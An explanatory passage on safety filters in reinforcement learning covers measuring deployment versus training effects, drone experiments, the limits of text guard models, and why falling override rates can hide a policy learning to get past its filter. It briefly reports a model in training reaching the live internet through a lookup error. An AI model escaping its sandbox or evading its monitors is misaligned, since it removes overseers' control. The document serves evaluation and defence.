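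Sandboxes also fail to block some actions. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through an error in the system that looks up web addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports, using OpenAI's own figures, that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. However fast the alert, the effect on the policy depends on whether the attempt is later included in the update and with what reward.

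### What doesn't carry over from robotics

The optimality theorem for filtered training requires an exact set of safe actions, which nobody has for text. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the reader, the context and the rules someone has written down, whereas a collision is a physical event. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report found that public test sets are labeled under different rules. One of its guard models scored 90.9 out of 100 on the prompts in one set when it counted controversial cases as unsafe, and 75.3 when it counted them as safe. On another set, counting them as safe scored higher, at 80.9 compared with 66.2.

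Masking and projection are also hard to apply to text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so a designer can't list the safe ones and mask the rest. Projection is no better, because "take two tablets" is very close to "take twenty tablets" by most measures of text similarity. The practical override is therefore a fixed refusal or error message, which is the kind of replacement that causes the most action aliasing. A graded penalty can't easily grow with the size of the correction either, and usually follows the guard's score for how suspicious the text is instead.

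Some robot filters simulate what happens next. This is less reliable with text, because the simulated continuations are only samples and another learned model has to judge each one. The Qwen3Guard researchers used a similar idea to label training data for their streaming guard. They had several language models continue an unfinished answer, and marked a token as the start of unsafe content if at least 85% of the continuations were judged unsafe or controversial and another model also judged the text so far to be unsafe. They chose 85% because it matched human judgements well.

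Robots sometimes have learned filters too, but researchers can test those on simple problems with a known answer, as *FAITH* did with the moving point. Researchers often check a language model's learned guard with another learned model. On the same test, one judge classified 13.5% of the hybrid-reward policy's answers as unsafe, and the other classified 1.9%. When the guard is a probe inside the policy's own network, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, each update to the policy can change the probe's input, even though the probe itself is unchanged.

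## Measuring what the filter contributes

To measure what a safety filter contributes, engineers usually switch it off after training and see how much performance drops. As in the example of the two cars at the start, that drop depends on both what the policy learned and what the filter does. Separating these two effects requires at least one more group of policies.

### Three effects

Let Y(t, d) be the average outcome for policies that trained with the filter on (t = 1) or off (t = 0) and then ran with it on (d = 1) or off (d = 0). The outcome can be the return, the success rate or the number of accidents.

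The *deployment effect* is the change from switching the filter on for a policy that has finished training:

D(t) = Y(t, 1) − Y(t, 0)

The *training effect* is the change from having had the filter on during training, with the same setting in deployment:

T(d) = Y(1, d) − Y(0, d)

The *interaction* is the difference between the deployment effects for the two kinds of policy:

I = D(1) − D(0)

The interaction also equals T(1) − T(0). If it is zero, the filter adds the same amount in deployment whether or not the policy trained with it. When the outcome is the return, filter dependence makes the interaction positive by lowering Y(1, 0), and learning to cooperate with the filter does so by raising Y(1, 1).

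Switching the filter off after training gives only D(1). Suppose a robot that trained through a filter succeeds in 95% of runs with it and 40% without it, so the filter seems to be worth 55 points. If ordinary training without a filter would have produced a robot that succeeds in 90% of runs by itself, then T(0) is −50. The gain from using a filter throughout, compared with never using one, is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = D(1) + T(0) = 55 − 50 = 5 points

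Most of the filter's apparent contribution then makes up for a weakness caused by training through it. If ordinary training would also have reached only 40%, T(0) would be zero and all 55 points would be a real gain. The switch-off test gives the same result in both cases.

### The quadrotor study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested simulated drones in all four combinations. The task was the five-second figure-eight described at the start, which has a maximum return of 250 and runs slightly outside the permitted region.

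Their *predictive safety filter* plans 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. It searches for a sequence of thrusts that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, respects every limit, and ends in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe. The plan leaves room for a bounded error in the filter's model of the drone. The filter executes the first set of thrusts, then plans again.

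The researchers trained each version using PPO with five random seeds. In four versions, the drone trained without a filter, and each step outside the limits incurred a penalty β. In the other four, the filter was on, a penalty of weight α applied to the squared correction, and every episode began in a state that the filter could certify as safe. The trained policies then flew from 100 certified starting states. The returns in the table exclude all penalties, and the last column measures how abruptly the thrusts changed during filtered flights.

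| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Apparent effect of the filter | Jerkiness, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | −21.9 | 16.4 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | −20.7 | 10.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | −11.9 | 4.7 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | −7.7 | 3.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | +201.4 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | +182.9 | 7.5 |
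| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | +0.1 | 3.0 |

The same filter seems to lower the return by 21.9 points, raise it by 201.4 or make no difference, depending on the policy. When α = 0.1 is compared with β = 0, the training effect is +12.4 with the filter on and −210.9 with it off, so the interaction is 223.3. Nearly all of that comes from the policy's collapse when the filter is off, and the rest from the policy working better with the filter. Using a filter throughout lowers the return by 9.5 points compared with never using one, which is a modest loss for keeping the drone inside limits that the course itself crosses.

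Results with the filter on give little warning of the collapse. Raising α from 1 to 10 changed the filtered return by less than four points and the unfiltered return by almost 180. The violation rate during training gives no warning either, because the drones broke a limit on 0.22% or 0.23% of training steps at every value of α, whether or not the final policy could fly without the filter. These violations occurred only because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan.

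The filter, the correction penalty and the safe starting states together produced this training effect. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drones with every combination of the three changes and found that the penalty and the safe starts each improved the return, but they report unfiltered returns only for all three changes together. The filter also differed slightly between training and testing. It was set to stay close to the policy's next action in training and to its next two actions in testing.

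The returns also varied a lot, with spreads of 13 to 17 points for filtered flights. These spreads combine differences between starting states with differences between training runs. Five runs would be too few to establish a training effect of 12.4 points if the spread came entirely from the training runs, but the effect would be clear if it came entirely from the starting states.

An average can also hide rare failures. At α = 10, the spread was 14.0 with the filter and 50.0 without it. If 95% of the unfiltered flights had scored about 222 points and 5% had scored nothing, the average and spread would both be close to the measured values. In that case, removing the filter would slightly improve most flights' scores and reduce a few to zero.

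Most importantly, return doesn't measure safety. All eight kinds of policy broke the limits with the filter off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations, and none broke them with the filter on. At α = 10, the deployment effect is therefore zero for return but not for violations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real robots, which completed about 80% of their tasks with or without a safety filter and had no violations with it on.

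Much of the reduction in jerkiness seems to come from penalising the policy near the limits, with or without a filter. The score fell from 16.4 at β = 0 to 3.8 with filtered training at α = 10, but a policy trained without the filter at β = 0.1 scored 4.7 and earned almost the same return. With filtered training, the drone still learned faster and committed far fewer violations during training, as described earlier.

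The researchers then flew five policies on a real Crazyflie 2.0 drone, five times each, with the filter always on. The maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

The best policy trained with the filter beat ordinary training by 52.6 points when ordinary training had no violation penalty, and by 4.4 points when it had one. The ordinary policy trained with the penalty flew more smoothly than any policy trained with the filter. These flights measure the training effect with the filter on, but not the deployment effect or the interaction, because both require returns with the filter off.

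### Removing the override and the penalty together

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained policies that choose an action and how long to hold it before the next decision. Longer waits are better because they reduce communication. Three of the tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and hovering a drone in a vertical plane. The filter predicts the machine's tilt at the next decision. If the predicted tilt passes a threshold, a backup controller takes over and the wait drops to the minimum. Each override also reduces the policy's reward by 100 points.

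When the researchers removed both the override and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the drone. They concluded that the filter is essential because it shapes what the policy learns and provides a minimum level of safety in deployment.

The researchers compared Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 0), but the penalty also differed between the two. The drop could therefore come from removing the override in training, the penalty in training, or the override in testing. On the cart and the drone, they also used the reward setting that worked best for the full method, which may have disadvantaged the version without a filter.

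If the filter overrides no decisions during an episode, switching it off would change nothing, so the deployment effect for that episode is zero. On the cart, the filter overrode 0.04% of decisions. A 50-second episode contains about 160 decisions, so there was roughly one override every 15 episodes. Even if switching the filter off had cut the wait from the maximum to the minimum in each affected episode, the average would have fallen by only about 0.02 seconds. Most of the 0.141-second drop must therefore come from training. The argument doesn't work for the drone, which averaged three or four overrides per episode.

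In a fourth task, hovering in three dimensions, the filter never overrode the policy in 100 test episodes. The deployment effect in those episodes was therefore zero, and the comparison isolates the combined training effect of the override and the penalty. Training without them left the average wait about the same (0.310 seconds against 0.302) but roughly doubled the drone's roll. Each version was trained only once, so the difference in roll could be due to chance.

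Haroon and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of the override and the penalty by training policies with an adjustable penalty and no override. These policies waited 21% to 52% less than the full method on the first three tasks. On the fourth, they waited slightly longer and had no violations. However, the full method used a fixed penalty, so the missing override may not explain the whole gap.

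The paper gives the full method's violation rate as zero "by construction". The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that the backup controller reduces a combined measure of the machine's deviation. The researchers acknowledge that one part of that measure, such as the tilt, can still grow for a moment. Counting violations in the recorded motion would show whether the rate was in fact zero.

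### What a falling override rate means

Switching a filter off to measure what it contributes can be dangerous, so engineers often use the override rate instead. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines this rate as an average over the states that the filtered policy visits, and treats a high value as a sign of misalignment between the filter and the policy. The rate depends on where the policy goes, what it proposes there, and which of those proposals the filter changes, so it can fall without safety improving.

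Suppose a car spends 20% of its time in narrow streets, where half its proposals are unsafe, and all its proposals elsewhere are safe. At first the filter catches every unsafe proposal, so the override rate is 10%. By the end of training it has fallen to 2%. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Safer proposals:** the car still spends 20% of its time in narrow streets, but only a tenth of its proposals there are unsafe.
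- **Avoidance:** the car now spends only 4% of its time there, and half its proposals are still unsafe.
- **More misses:** the car spends 20% of its time there and half its proposals are unsafe, but the filter now catches only a fifth of them.

| | Override rate | Override rate on the original mix of streets | Steps with an unsafe executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 10% | 10% | 0% |
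| Safer proposals | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Avoidance | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| More misses | 2% | 2% | 8% |

To detect avoidance, engineers can save a sample of states from early in training and check what the final policy proposes in those states. Avoidance isn't necessarily bad, since a careful driver also stays out of some streets. It is a problem if the car will later have to use the streets it has avoided, or if the filter was wrong to block its actions there.

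To detect unsafe actions that the filter missed, evaluators need a judgement of the executed actions that doesn't come from the filter, such as a simulator's collision count, measured distances or human review. Reviewers should choose at random from the actions that the filter let through. If they check 3,000 and find none unsafe, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the actions it lets through are unsafe.

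Filter-off simulation helps distinguish a policy that proposes safer actions from one that avoids the narrow streets, provided that some runs start there. It is less useful for detecting misses if engineers look only at the change in unsafe actions, because a deployment effect near zero can mean either that the policy is safe alone or that the filter no longer stops its unsafe actions. In the last row of the table, switching the filter off would raise unsafe actions only from 8% to 10% of steps. In the earlier three-action example, it would change nothing, because the trained policy always proposed the action that the filter missed.

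A second filter that was not used in training can also reveal what the training filter misses. It runs in the background and records which actions it would have overridden. If the training filter's override rate falls from 10% to 2% while the second filter's falls only from 12% to 11%, the policy has probably learned to get past the training filter. If both rates fall, the cause could be either safer proposals or avoidance. The test is weak if both filters were trained on the same data, because they may miss the same actions. Once engineers use the second filter to choose between policies, they also start selecting for actions it misses.

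Override rates can also change even if the policy stays the same. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the pendulum's mass by 30%, the override rate for one trained policy rose from 0% to 30%. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) changed the filter instead. Its method kept the test systems safe with an average of 313 overrides, compared with 473 for a baseline.

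A policy with an override rate of zero can still be poor. Several of the pendulum policies that Haroon and colleagues trained with PPO needed no overrides because they had settled on the shortest possible wait, or close to it. They were safe but had learned almost nothing about saving communication.

In the paper on runtime shields, an override is necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have followed without it. A simulator can test this by rerunning from the override and letting the policy's proposed action through, but the result depends on whether the filter is then turned back on. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and a cautious filter brakes one step earlier than it has to. If the simulator lets only that one action through, the filter brakes on the next step and the car still stops in time, so the override looks unnecessary. If the filter stays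 off for the rest of the run, the car might hit the wall, which would make the same override look necessary.

Counting overrides also gives a small correction the same weight as a large one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* instead measures how far each proposal breaks the filter's rule. Under the control barrier rule described earlier, a robot may approach an obstacle no faster than k · h, where h is now the distance to the edge of a safety margin around the obstacle. The *residual* is the amount, if any, by which the approach speed exceeds this limit. For robots that control their velocity directly, the paper proves that an unfiltered robot that starts outside the margin never collides if its residual always stays below k times the margin's width. With k = 1 per second and a 10-centimetre margin, the robot can exceed the limit by almost 10 centimetres per second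 at every step without a collision.

A simple formula gives the residual without running the filter's optimisation. The paper's bounds held for all 75 trained policies checked. But the residual uses the same distances and safety rule as the filter, so it can't reveal an error in either.

### A minimal evaluation

A minimal evaluation needs four kinds of training: with both the override and the correction penalty, with each alone, and with neither. In penalty-only training, the filter calculates a correction and the software subtracts the penalty, but the system still carries out the action the policy proposed. This is straightforward in a simulator but may be too dangerous on a physical machine. Yang and colleagues trained all four kinds of policy, but tested two of them only with the filter off.

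Everything else should be the same for all four, including the starting states, number of training steps, tuning effort, and rule for choosing which saved version of a policy to test. That rule can greatly affect the results. On the cart, Haroon and colleagues' best saved policies waited 0.308 seconds on average with 0.04% overrides, while the final ones waited 0.150 seconds with 11.6% overrides.

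The engineers then freeze the filter and test every policy with it on and off, using the same starting states and disturbances. For each test they record the return, the override rate and the violations, counting violations without relying on the filter. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also recommends publishing the detector's specification and the data used to calibrate it, since the override rate depends on the detector's threshold.

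Researchers should repeat each kind of training with several seeds, calculate the deployment effect for each run, and then average over runs. A hundred flights by one policy give a good estimate of the effect for that policy, but they don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

The same results can support several decisions, each with its own comparison. In the table, t refers only to the override, so the penalty must be the same on both sides of the comparison.

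| Decision | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Should a filter that will stay on also run during training? | Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 1) |
| Can the filter come off after training? | Y(1, 0) with Y(1, 1) |
| Does filtered training produce a better unfiltered policy than ordinary training? | Y(1, 0) with Y(0, 0) |
| Should a policy that trained without a filter get one now? | Y(0, 1) with Y(0, 0) |

If the override rate falls during training, the evaluation also needs the saved states and a second filter or another independent judge. A team that can't safely switch the filter off on a physical machine can still make the first comparison there, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with a real drone. For the other three, the team needs a simulator, and the results are only as reliable as the simulator's model of the machine near the limits, where the filter would normally step in.
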